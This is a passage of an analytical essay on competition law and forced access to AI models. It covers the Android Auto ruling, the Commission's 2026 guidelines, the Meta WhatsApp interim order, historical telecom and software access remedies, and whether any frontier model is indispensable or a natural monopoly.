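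The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant firm has developed a digital platform for others to use as well as itself. Refusing access to such a platform may be abusive even if access would only make the outsider's app more attractive to consumers. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the Court distinguished a platform created for third parties from Mediaprint's delivery network, which it regarded as built for the owner's own use. Because the owner of such a platform never chose to keep it to itself, an order to admit one more app does not override that choice.

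An authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition. But the Court did not think Google could escape liability merely because Enel and its competitors had stayed in the market, or even grown, without Android Auto. In *AliveCor v. Apple*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held that the essential facilities doctrine did not entitle AliveCor to the data that would make the best product. In Europe, the fact that access would make a product more appealing can be enough to start the inquiry, provided the platform was open to others.

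Google could still justify a refusal if admitting the app would endanger the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or if it was technically impossible for some other reason. The lack of a template was not a sufficient excuse on its own. Where none of the exceptions applied, Google had to develop a template within a reasonable time. The Court allowed it to ask for appropriate payment, which should reflect the needs of the firm requesting access, the actual cost of the work and Google's right to an appropriate benefit from it. The two firms could still disagree about how long the work should take and how much profit the price could include, and so could an AI developer and a customer that asked it to adapt a model.

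The Council of State later upheld the AGCM's decision, as Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) called the Luxembourg ruling controversial. One reason is that it can penalize openness, because a company that lets others onto its platform may later have to justify each exclusion, while *Bronner* protects a company that keeps its platform to itself. This gives an AI developer approaching dominance some reason to sell only finished applications and never offer an API. The incentive is probably weak, since API sales bring in a lot of money and a young company seldom plans around the duties it would have if it became dominant. It might matter more when an established developer decides whether to open a new model or service.

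### The Commission's 2026 Guidelines

On 3 September 2026, the Commission adopted its first Guidelines on unlawful exclusion of competitors by dominant firms. They replaced its 2009 document on enforcement priorities. They don't bind the European courts, and the Commission can depart from them if it gives reasons, but national courts and authorities may use them as a guide.

In the Guidelines, the European Commission uses the term "refusal to supply" only when a dominant firm owns an input that it established or developed "solely for its own use" and refuses another firm access to it. The Commission then applies the *Bronner* conditions, which require that the input be indispensable and that the refusal be capable of eliminating all effective competition from the firm that asked. The Commission justifies this strictness by the incentive to invest, much as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Trinko*,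 and also by the owner's property rights and freedom of contract.

The Commission considers an input indispensable only if nobody can realistically and viably duplicate it, no equivalent is available elsewhere, and the applicant needs it to enter the market or stay in it viably. A substitute normally defeats the claim even if it is less advantageous. The time needed to duplicate the input also matters, which could become important in AI, where a model may be the best available for only a few months. For intellectual property, the Commission also requires the refusal to limit technical development, for instance by preventing a new product. That product may compete with the owner's but must not be essentially a copy of it.

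Everything else that hinders access to an input falls into a broader category, "access restrictions", for which indispensability is not a condition. Here the Commission asks only whether the conduct departs from competition on the merits, meaning competition through better or cheaper products, and whether it is capable of excluding competitors. The more important the input is to the firm seeking it, the likelier such exclusion becomes. The Commission gives four examples:

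- The dominant firm disrupts supplies to an existing customer that competes with it downstream, although the customer's orders are ordinary and it follows normal commercial practice.
- It developed the input so that others could use it, and then denies or restricts access.
- It breaks an obligation in legislation, regulation or a contract that limits its freedom to decide about access.
- It degrades or delays access through unfair conditions, for example by failing to set transparent prices or to answer requests in good time.

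The first example comes from *Commercial Solvents* (1974), in which a chemical company began making a tuberculosis drug and stopped selling the raw material to an Italian firm that made the same drug. It resembles Anthropic cutting off the coding firm Windsurf in 2025. The third example could cover a developer that stops supplying a customer in breach of their contract. Neither example would help a customer of a developer that is not dominant.

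These categories are fairly easy to apply to AI models in the clearest cases. A model sold through a public API is an input that the developer built at least partly for others, so a dominant developer that refused one customer would face the looser test. The weights of a closed model, or a model that only the developer's staff use, would fall under *Bronner*. A model supplied to a few chosen partners is harder to classify. An excluded firm would argue that the developer had built the model for others, and the developer would answer that it had dealt with each partner separately and had never offered the model generally.

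The facts of *Bronner* show how uncertain that line is. Mediaprint delivered one newspaper it did not publish, *Wirtschaftsblatt*, whose publisher had also hired Mediaprint to print it and sell it through kiosks. On a literal reading of the 2026 text, Mediaprint's service was not "solely for its own use", so a publisher in Bronner's position today could argue for the easier test. The Commission surely did not mean to reverse the case its strict test is based on, but it has not explained how many outside users, or what kind, would take an input out of the stricter category.

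The consultation gave companies no formal chance to comment on how the European Commission would interpret two judgments used in the final text, *Android Auto* and *Lukoil Bulgaria*. According to the Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, a draft appeared on 1 August 2024, comments closed on 31 October, and a workshop for interested parties followed on 13 February 2025. The Court decided *Android Auto* twelve days after the workshop, so the draft could not take into account the judgment behind the example about inputs built for others. That judgment substantially narrows the protection that *Bronner* gives companies. From *Lukoil Bulgaria*, decided in December 2025, the Commission takes the rule that a firm does not fully "own" an input if legislation or a contract limits its control over access. The Commission adds that an input bought through a competitive process counts as one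 the firm developed itself.

### AI assistants on WhatsApp

In the main European access dispute so far, AI companies are the ones seeking access. Meta owns WhatsApp, which had more than 37 million users in Italy in 2025 according to the Italian competition authority (AGCM), and also makes an assistant called Meta AI. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. Until late 2025, other companies could use it to offer WhatsApp users general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT and smaller products such as Luzia and Poke.

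On 15 October 2025, Meta announced new terms that banned these assistants from 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only one on the platform. The Italian authority had been investigating Meta since July over the prominence it gave Meta AI in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to its case in November. In December it imposed interim measures (AGCM, 2025), which are temporary orders that protect competition during an investigation. The Commission opened its own case on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area.

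Meta readmitted the assistants on 4 March 2026, but for a fee. The European Commission provisionally concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). It also extended the EU case to Italy, which ended the AGCM's jurisdiction. The AGCM closed its investigation on 8 June (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

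The next day the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free for the assistants. The legal basis, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), was that Meta, "at first sight", was dominant in consumer messaging apps and had refused access to "an infrastructure developed for and previously open to third parties". This places the case under *Android Auto* rather than *Bronner*. The difference probably matters a great deal, because ChatGPT and its competitors also reach people through their own apps and websites, which Meta could have presented as substitutes under *Bronner*.

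Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that Meta's ban was a refusal to deal under *Android Auto* and probably unlawful on that basis alone. The Guidelines require somewhat more. For this kind of refusal, the Commission does not have to prove that access is indispensable, but it must still prove that the ban could exclude competitors. This will be harder if most people who use assistants never look for them on WhatsApp.

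Meta and the Commission also disagree about price. Meta complained that the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, answered that Meta only had to return to what it had done by choice until January (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). She added that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

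Meta's objection has some force, since the Court in *Android Auto* expressly allowed a platform owner to charge. But the Commission was making a temporary order and needed terms it could impose quickly. By using Meta's earlier terms, it avoided having to calculate a fair fee. A customer cut off from a model's API could ask for the same remedy, with the developer's last price as the benchmark. If the developer had never sold the model, there would be no earlier terms to use.

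The case also matters for AI because the Commission acted quickly. It took less than eight months from Meta's announcement of its ban, whereas Enel waited more than six years from its first request to the Court's ruling. The Commission had used interim measures only once since its current powers took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001 it had issued an interim order requiring IMS Health to license its map of Germany, but the EU court suspended the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* suggests that this experience helped deter the Commission from using interim measures for nearly two decades. Meta is also a designated gatekeeper for WhatsApp under the Digital Markets Act, but Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests that the Commission may have preferred Article 102 because the matter was urgent.

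Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure on the system justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order will last until the main investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

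If the General Court accepts the Commission's reasoning, the precedent could also be used against AI developers that refuse access. OpenAI benefits from the order as the maker of ChatGPT, but it also built an API for other companies to use, and in August 2026 it gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. Cursor's owner could describe that API as the Commission described WhatsApp's, though it would first have to prove that OpenAI is dominant.

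## What happened where access was forced?

Forced access is useful only if a competitor can build a business on it. The longest record is in telephony, where the American government made the Bell companies share their patents in 1956, their long-distance connections from 1984 and their local networks from 1996. Microsoft's server software is a European example. Competitors multiplied in some of these cases, but in others most were gone within ten years.

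### Long-distance calls after the break-up of AT&T

In the 1970s AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States and about the same share of long-distance service. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, making much the same accusation as MCI, that AT&T used its local wires to keep competitors out of the long-distance market. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms known as the Baby Bells. These firms had to connect every long-distance carrier on the same terms, an obligation called equal access. Customers could now choose a long-distance carrier and dial as usual, whereas MCI's customers used to dial extra digits for each call.

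Competitors arrived quickly. Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner (1998), in *Long Distance Market Shares*, counted 223 carriers with their own regular customers at the end of 1987 and 621 at the end of 1996. The table shows each company's percentage of all long-distance carriers' revenue. The figures up to 1997 come from the same paper, and those for 2001 come from the FCC (2003).

| Year | AT&T | MCI | Sprint | All others |
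|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 90.1 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1988 | 74.6 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| 1992 | 60.8 | 16.7 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 1997 | 44.5 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 26.5 |
| 2001 | just under 38 | almost 24 | 9 | about 30 |

AT&T's long-distance business lost market share but still grew. Its revenue rose from $35 billion in 1984 to $39 billion in 1997, and its interstate traffic doubled while competitors' traffic grew more than tenfold.

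Prices are harder to interpret. The yearly changes in the FCC's *Rates and Price Indices* add up to a fall of about a third in the price of interstate calls between the end of 1983 and the end of 1990. Consumer prices overall rose by about a third in that period, so the real price of a call roughly halved. But local telephone charges rose by about 50%. Before the break-up, AT&T had charged more than cost for long-distance calls and used some of the money to keep local service cheap. From 1984 regulators raised part of that money through a fixed monthly charge on each telephone line instead, and cut the fees that long-distance carriers paid to reach local customers. The FCC calls those lower fees a major reason for cheaper calls. The Consumer Federation of America found in a survey that savings on long-distance calls had not made up for households' higher local bills (press article collected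 by the Congressional Research Service, 1987).

Noll (1997), in *A Study of Long-distance Rates*, doubts that competition lowered prices at all. He plotted AT&T's price for a call between New York and Los Angeles from 1915 to 1993 and found that it fell at a nearly constant percentage rate for almost eighty years. The price rose in the early 1980s, then dropped sharply, and was back on the old trend line by 1990. Noll attributes the long decline to better technology, from vacuum tubes to optical fibre. He also calculates that between 1984 and 1992 AT&T saved $2.5 billion a year in fees to local companies but spent an extra $1.3 billion a year on advertising and sales.

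Noll's trend line can't show what would have happened without the break-up, since the old rate of decline might not have continued. The break-up also partly influenced the technology. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its number of important patents did not fall. There is therefore strong evidence that the remedy brought in competitors and new inventions, but mixed evidence on whether it made calls cheaper.

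We can't credit equal access alone, because it came with the break-up of AT&T. The Baby Bells had no nationwide long-distance service of their own to protect, so they had little to gain by giving MCI a bad connection. The break-up also freed them to buy equipment from other suppliers. In 1982 the local companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, but by 1986 they bought only 58% from it.

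### Sharing local networks after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the Baby Bells and other established local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, a practice called unbundling. Rather than breaking up the Baby Bells again, Congress rewarded them for opening their networks by letting them sell long-distance service to their local customers. By May 2003 the FCC had approved their applications to do so in 41 states.

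Under the Act, lease prices were to reflect cost, and in August 1996 the FCC chose a formula. It based the price of a line or a switch on the cost of providing it with the most efficient technology then available, regardless of what the owner had spent. State regulators had to use the formula to set a dollar price for every element of every network. The owners objected that they could not recover their real costs, and the dispute lasted until the Supreme Court upheld the formula in 2002.

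A separate dispute over what the owners had to lease lasted even longer. In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's list of elements to be leased because the agency had not properly considered which ones competitors needed. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected later versions in 2002 and 2004. In early 2005 the FCC dropped the duty to lease switches for ordinary residential lines. The most popular form of entry had depended on leasing those switches.

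By then many of the entrants had already failed. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad leased bare copper lines and added their own equipment to sell fast internet connections. All three filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and only Covad survived. Their trouble came partly from heavy borrowing before the technology crash and partly from access rules that left them dependent on the Baby Bells to fill orders promptly, which the Baby Bells did not always do, as the unfilled orders behind *Trinko* show.

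AT&T and MCI, now competing for local customers, had more success leasing complete lines, including switching, and selling service under their own names. In 2004 competitors of all kinds served nearly a fifth of American telephone lines. After that year's court ruling, AT&T stopped looking for new residential customers. The two largest users of forced access were then bought by companies they had leased from. SBC, one of the Baby Bells, bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon, which had grown out of another, bought MCI a few weeks later.

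Europe began forcing access later and kept doing so. An EU regulation required the former state monopolies to unbundle their local lines, which meant leasing them to competitors, from January 2001. In France, a new company called Free used these lines to sell broadband for about €30 a month and became one of the country's main providers. In Britain, few competitors leased lines until BT agreed in 2005 to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to serve BT's own retail business and its competitors on the same terms. The number of unbundled lines in Britain rose from a few hundred thousand at the end of 2005 to more than five million by 2009.

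Part of the difference comes from cable television. Most American homes could get broadband from a cable company, so the FCC could end some leasing duties and still expect competition between two networks. Many European homes had only the telephone line. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* draws a lesson for AI from the American experience. Lawrence, then policy director of the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, argues in the paper that competition between network owners did more to encourage upgrades than rules requiring them to share facilities. But the British experience suggests that sharing can work where there is only one network, if the owner loses the ability to favor itself.

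### Microsoft's server protocols

The European Commission's 2004 decision gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose its server protocols, the rules that office servers and Windows computers use to exchange messages. Sun Microsystems had first asked for this information in 1998. Within days of the decision, Sun settled its disputes with Microsoft for almost $2 billion, so the company that had started the case no longer needed the remedy.

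Microsoft asked the EU court to suspend the order and lost in December 2004. It then delivered documentation that the Commission, advised by an independent computer scientist, considered incomplete and unusable. In July 2006 the Commission fined it €280.5 million for failing to comply.

Microsoft and the Commission then argued over price. Microsoft first asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the secret information and 3.87% for a licence to the related patents. Few firms accepted terms close to these. In October 2007, after losing its main appeal, Microsoft cut the price of the information to a single payment of €10,000. In 2008 the Commission fined it another €899 million for having charged too much until then, and the General Court reduced that fine to €860 million in 2012. Microsoft's fines in the case came to more than €1.6 billion, including the original €497 million.

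The best-known beneficiary was Samba, free software that lets computers without Windows act as servers on a Windows network. Its volunteer developers had worked out much of the protocol by studying the messages between Windows machines. They could not pay a percentage of revenue on a product they gave away, but they could manage a flat fee. In December 2007 a non-profit foundation paid the €10,000 and obtained the documentation for them. The developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish the code they wrote using them. In 2008 Microsoft put tens of thousands of pages of protocol documentation online for anyone to read.

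Samba 4.0, released in December 2012, could take over the central job of managing users and passwords in a Windows office, and Microsoft's documentation and engineers had helped to make that possible. The remedy therefore produced a real alternative, but only more than eight years after the decision. Samba's developers could wait because they did not need the income. A commercial start-up could not have waited that long. After eight years, an AI application firm would also be winning access to a model that had been obsolete for most of the case.

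### The Bell Labs patents

The most carefully measured forced-access remedy is the oldest of the four. In 1949 the government sued AT&T, accusing it of monopolizing telephone equipment, and asked the court to separate Western Electric from the company. The Department of Defense, which relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied against a break-up. The parties settled in January 1956 on milder terms. AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who applied, and later patents for a reasonable royalty. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

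The settlement covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Only 42% of them mainly concerned telephone equipment. The rest came from Bell Labs' wartime projects and basic research, and covered fields from electronics to machine tools.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used citations to measure how much other inventors built on these patents, since a new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, even when those are free to use. The study compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents owned by others, matched by year, technical field and number of citations received before 1949. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. They diverged in 1955, when word of the coming settlement had begun to spread, and converged again in 1960, when the average patent in the sample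 expired.

Without the settlement, a Bell patent would have received an estimated 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. It received 0.020 more, an increase of 17%. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from everyone else by about 6%. Before 1956, Bell had preferred to trade licences for the use of other firms' patents, and new companies had few patents to offer.

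A general surge of interest in Bell's technology could have produced the same pattern. Watzinger and colleagues checked this with four large companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, that already had patent agreements with Bell and so gained nothing from the settlement. These companies did not cite Bell's patents more often after 1955. Bell built on its own patents somewhat less, but the decline offset less than a third of the gain elsewhere. The researchers valued the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion, an upper limit because some might have appeared anyway.

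Almost none of this increase was in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but they had hardly anyone to sell it to. AT&T's local companies controlled about 85% of the country's local telephone facilities, bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others. A witness told Congress that it was "a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds that innovation rose only outside telecommunications.

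This finding depends on the assumption that free licences would have had similar effects in every industry if all had been equally open to newcomers. The rise in telecommunications patenting after the 1984 break-up, which gave equipment makers new customers, supports this assumption.

The 1956 remedy is also a poor precedent for requiring developers to share each new AI model. It made only existing patents free, so AT&T could still charge for later inventions. Regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, whereas an AI developer has no guaranteed return.

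### How far would an AI model fit?

In 1999, Lipsky and Sidak argued in *Essential Facilities* that a duty to share was most likely to be useful where many competitors already use the facility, it has spare capacity, and newcomers want the same terms as existing users. They considered such orders unworkable in most other cases, because the monopoly remains and someone must regulate it. Sidak had advised Microsoft, which was fighting an antitrust case at the time, but the record in telephony and software supports much of their argument. It also suggests that competitors need a stable connection to build on and a price that someone can check.

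A model's API only partly meets the requirement of a stable connection. The customer sends text and gets text back, in a simple format that changes little from one model to the next. But a coding assistant depends on how a particular model behaves, so its maker has to test and adjust it whenever the model changes. Lawrence notes that telephone networks upgrade their technology once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so an order that named a particular model would soon lose most of its value. Equal access avoided this problem by entitling MCI to a connection as good as AT&T's, whatever equipment that required. A court could similarly entitle a customer to whichever model the developer uses in its own competing application.

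A listed API price would let a court avoid the kind of pricing dispute that American telephone companies fought for six years. But API prices are usually per token, which is an imperfect unit because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same task. Without a public price, a regulator would have to decide how much of the cost of training, including failed experiments, each customer should pay. The FCC's formula would especially hurt AI developers because it bases prices on what an equivalent would cost to build today. As computing gets cheaper, that may be far below what the developer spent a year ago.

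The comparison between these four remedies and access to AI models is weakest on spare capacity, because none of the remedies had to ration a shortage on a comparable scale. Any number of people can use a patent or read a protocol document at once. Leasing a telephone line to a competitor required little extra capacity, because the customer's calls moved with the customer. An AI model needs computing power for every request, and Anthropic gave limited capacity as one reason for cutting off Windsurf in 2025.

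All of these remedies except the patent licences also needed continuing supervision. A federal judge, Harold Greene, oversaw the AT&T settlement until 1996, alongside the FCC. The European Commission had its technical adviser in the Microsoft case, and British regulators watched over Openreach. No American agency does this for AI models, and the Commission would have to build the expertise case by case. But a regulator alone is not enough. The FCC and a commission in every state administered the 1996 Act, and the rules still changed too often for entrants to plan.

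Whether the owner competes with the firms it must serve may matter as much as any of this. Forced access worked best where the owner did not compete with them, as with the Baby Bells after 1984 and Bell's patents outside telecommunications, and worked badly where the owner stood to lose customers, as Microsoft and the American local telephone companies did. An independent coding assistant that relies on Claude would be one of the harder cases, because Anthropic sells Claude Code. Forced access would work better for a firm that uses Claude to read medical scans or draft contracts, if Anthropic sold no competing product, but that firm would also have less need of a court. The 1956 settlement helped small inventors mainly by sparing them a negotiation with Bell, and a public API with a listed price already spares firms that kind of negotiation.

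## Is any frontier model indispensable?

Before ordering a developer to supply its model, a court would have to decide which market the model belongs to and whether the developer dominates it. In a case governed by *Bronner* or *MCI*, the court would also have to decide whether competitors could manage with a different model. In late 2026 a claimant would struggle to prove all of this against any single developer, even though three developers together supply most of the models that businesses pay for.

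### Where does the market end?

Authorities usually test a proposed market by imagining that one company controls everything in it and raises prices by 5% or 10%. If the company would lose money because too many customers switched to other products, the market is too narrow, and the authority adds those products to it.

Whether a frontier model is indispensable depends on the customer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. (Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon.) Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play ran on much weaker ones. A firm that translates hotel reviews therefore has dozens of possible suppliers, but the maker of a coding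 assistant has only a few.

Even among the best models, customers pay very different prices for similar test results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from all the main developers, found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting, compared with $1.27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 58 and 55, respectively, on its general index. Customers who pay about eight times as much for three more points must value those points highly or value something the tests don't measure. A court could take this as evidence that the cheaper model is not a close substitute.

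Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model took most of their usage from older versions of Sonnet and very little from other companies' models. A claimant might even argue that Claude is a market of its own for firms that have built their products around it. In *Kodak* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that one brand's spare parts could form a market, because people who already owned the equipment could not easily change brands. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, predicts that AI customers will become similarly tied to one model as they build workflows and agents around it. But American courts are reluctant to accept such a market when customers could have foreseen that they would be tied to one brand, and a firm can read an API's terms before signing up.

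### Shares depend on what is counted

The next step is normally to compare market shares, but nobody has figures that cover the whole AI market. Thomas (2026) examines revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, and finds that data from different sources are hard to combine because firms use models in so many ways.

Measuring the market by revenue leaves out uses such as a bank running an open-weight model on its own computers. Measuring it by token volume exaggerates the commercial importance of cheap models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability and handled less than 30% of tokens on OpenRouter. Even with 30% of tokens, at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would have earned only about 4% of the revenue.

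Download counts have the opposite problem to revenue because they leave out closed models such as Claude and GPT, which nobody can download. *The ATOM Report* (2026) relies on download counts from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. These counts also don't show whether a downloaded model serves one hobbyist or millions of customers. Web traffic mostly reflects consumer use. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) notes that a RAND study of visits to AI websites also could not count the use of downloaded models.

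Claude's market position depends on the measure. According to *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), it had less than 0.5% of the market for mobile AI assistants in December 2025 but earned more than 40 times as much per user as Google's Gemini. Among businesses, Menlo Ventures (2025) ranks Anthropic first, while a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* ranks OpenAI first. Both are investment firms, and each has invested in the company it ranks first. The web figures in the table come from AIMultiple's *LLM market share*.

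| What is counted | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs | 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | Menlo Ventures |
| Business spending on models | around the end of 2025 | not given | about 56% | not given | a16z |
| Visits to AI websites | August 2026 | 9% | 55% | 26.5% | AIMultiple |

The two business surveys may have counted different kinds of spending, and such surveys can be small. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) bases its mid-2025 figures on a survey of only 150 technical leaders. Later reports do not always add independent evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, states that three providers account for roughly 88% of API use by American businesses. Menlo's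 three shares also add up to 88%, so the figure probably comes from the same survey.

The European Commission's 2026 Guidelines, as a rough guide, treat dominance as unlikely below a 40% market share. Menlo's estimate puts Anthropic at exactly 40%, while a16z's puts OpenAI between the two American benchmarks of 50% and 70%. The size of competitors matters too. In 2003 an EU court upheld a finding that British Airways was dominant with a share of 39.7%, but its nearest competitor was several times smaller. Anthropic, at a similar share, has at least two large competitors.

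High shares are also weaker evidence that a model is indispensable when they don't last. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. AIMultiple reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi's share of developer usage, by one measure, rose from about 3% in May 2026 to 70% in July, after it cut prices and launched a stronger model. Xiaomi's jump is probably weak evidence about large companies, which take longer to change suppliers.

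Thomas concludes that when market shares cannot be measured properly, defining the market, calculating shares and assessing power become a single inquiry into how competition works. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, suggests tracking indicators for this inquiry such as entry, switching and changes among the leading firms.

Prices offer some evidence of whether a frontier model is indispensable. In September 2026, OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its previous flagship, then priced the next version 20% lower in November. Competition may have forced the cut, although lower running costs could also explain it. The analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge even when few customers switch to them. If so, a developer could have a large market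 share and still not be dominant.

### How close are the substitutes?

GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 were each the most capable model available for about a year. According to Demirer and colleagues, this pattern ended around April 2024, when Anthropic and Google briefly took the lead. Since then, the best model has changed much more often, usually with a small improvement over the previous one.

This continued in the autumn of 2026, though the order depended on the test. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with Astra by 23 October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set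 a new record. On Artificial Analysis's separate index, OpenAI's newest model was behind an Anthropic model in September, October and November. A developer can therefore keep the lead for longer than any of its models.

The top model's lead can be very small. In October Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and first for scientific research workflows and robotics. On another benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked the same model first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

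An application firm that lost access to Claude could turn to GPT or Gemini, so it would struggle to show that Claude is indispensable under *Bronner*. But OpenAI and Google also sell coding assistants, and each might have its own reasons to refuse a competitor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused independently, the firm would have no frontier supplier and no single monopolist to sue. EU law can treat several firms as collectively dominant, but the claimant must show that they effectively act as one in the market, which is difficult when they keep overtaking each other and cutting prices.

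Open-weight models are a more dependable alternative because nobody can cut off a customer that already has the weights. Any company with enough computing power can also host them for others, and Demirer and colleagues found at least ten hosts for each of 14 models. But open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to customers that cannot or will not use a Chinese model.

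Other estimates are somewhat longer. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which promotes open software, puts the delay at about 4.4 months for long tasks. In *Prediction* (2026), Dborin noticed in June that the gap on one popular index was shrinking and would reach zero on 3 December if the trend continued. Dborin then checked 18 benchmarks and found an average delay of just under five months, which had barely shrunk over time. Raschka's measurement, taken on the predicted date, suggests that the 18-benchmark check was the better guide.

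The gap also depends on how hard the tests are. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. The gap was widest in work such as scientific research, where GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%. But Kimi scored highest of all models on a test of general computer work in a command-line terminal.

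A three-month delay means an application firm can offer in December roughly what the leading model could do in September. That is usually enough to stay in business, as Cursor did when it built Composer on an earlier Kimi model. It helps less if customers will pay only for the best. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models stayed below 30% of tokens despite being 90% cheaper, which suggests that many customers do not regard them as full replacements.

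The alternative also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. In October 2026, Meta kept its most capable new model closed, then released the weights of a different model three days later. Mozilla reports that in the summer the American government considered banning open weights but decided against it. A court should therefore consider which models are available when the refusal happens and how long they are likely to stay available.

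### The natural-monopoly forecast

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Frontier models seem likely candidates because a developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Suppose training costs F and each answer costs c to produce. One firm can supply q answers for F + cq, while two firms with their own models would spend 2F + cq on the same number because they duplicate the training cost.

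Tejas Narechania, a law professor, argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI applications might be natural monopolies where development costs are very high and each new user makes the product better for the others. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made a similar forecast for the most capable models in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They recommended that authorities keep the market open to challengers and stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them. RAND researchers examined the same conditions in 2024.

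F has grown. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A newcomer also has to pay for researchers, data and many experimental runs before the final one.

Even with a high F, a large enough market can support several developers. If a model costs $5 billion to develop and half its sales revenue is left after running costs, its developer needs $10 billion in sales to break even. A market worth $10 billion over the model's life has room for only one such developer, but a market worth $40 billion has room for four. Menlo Ventures estimated that business spending on language models more than doubled, from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025.

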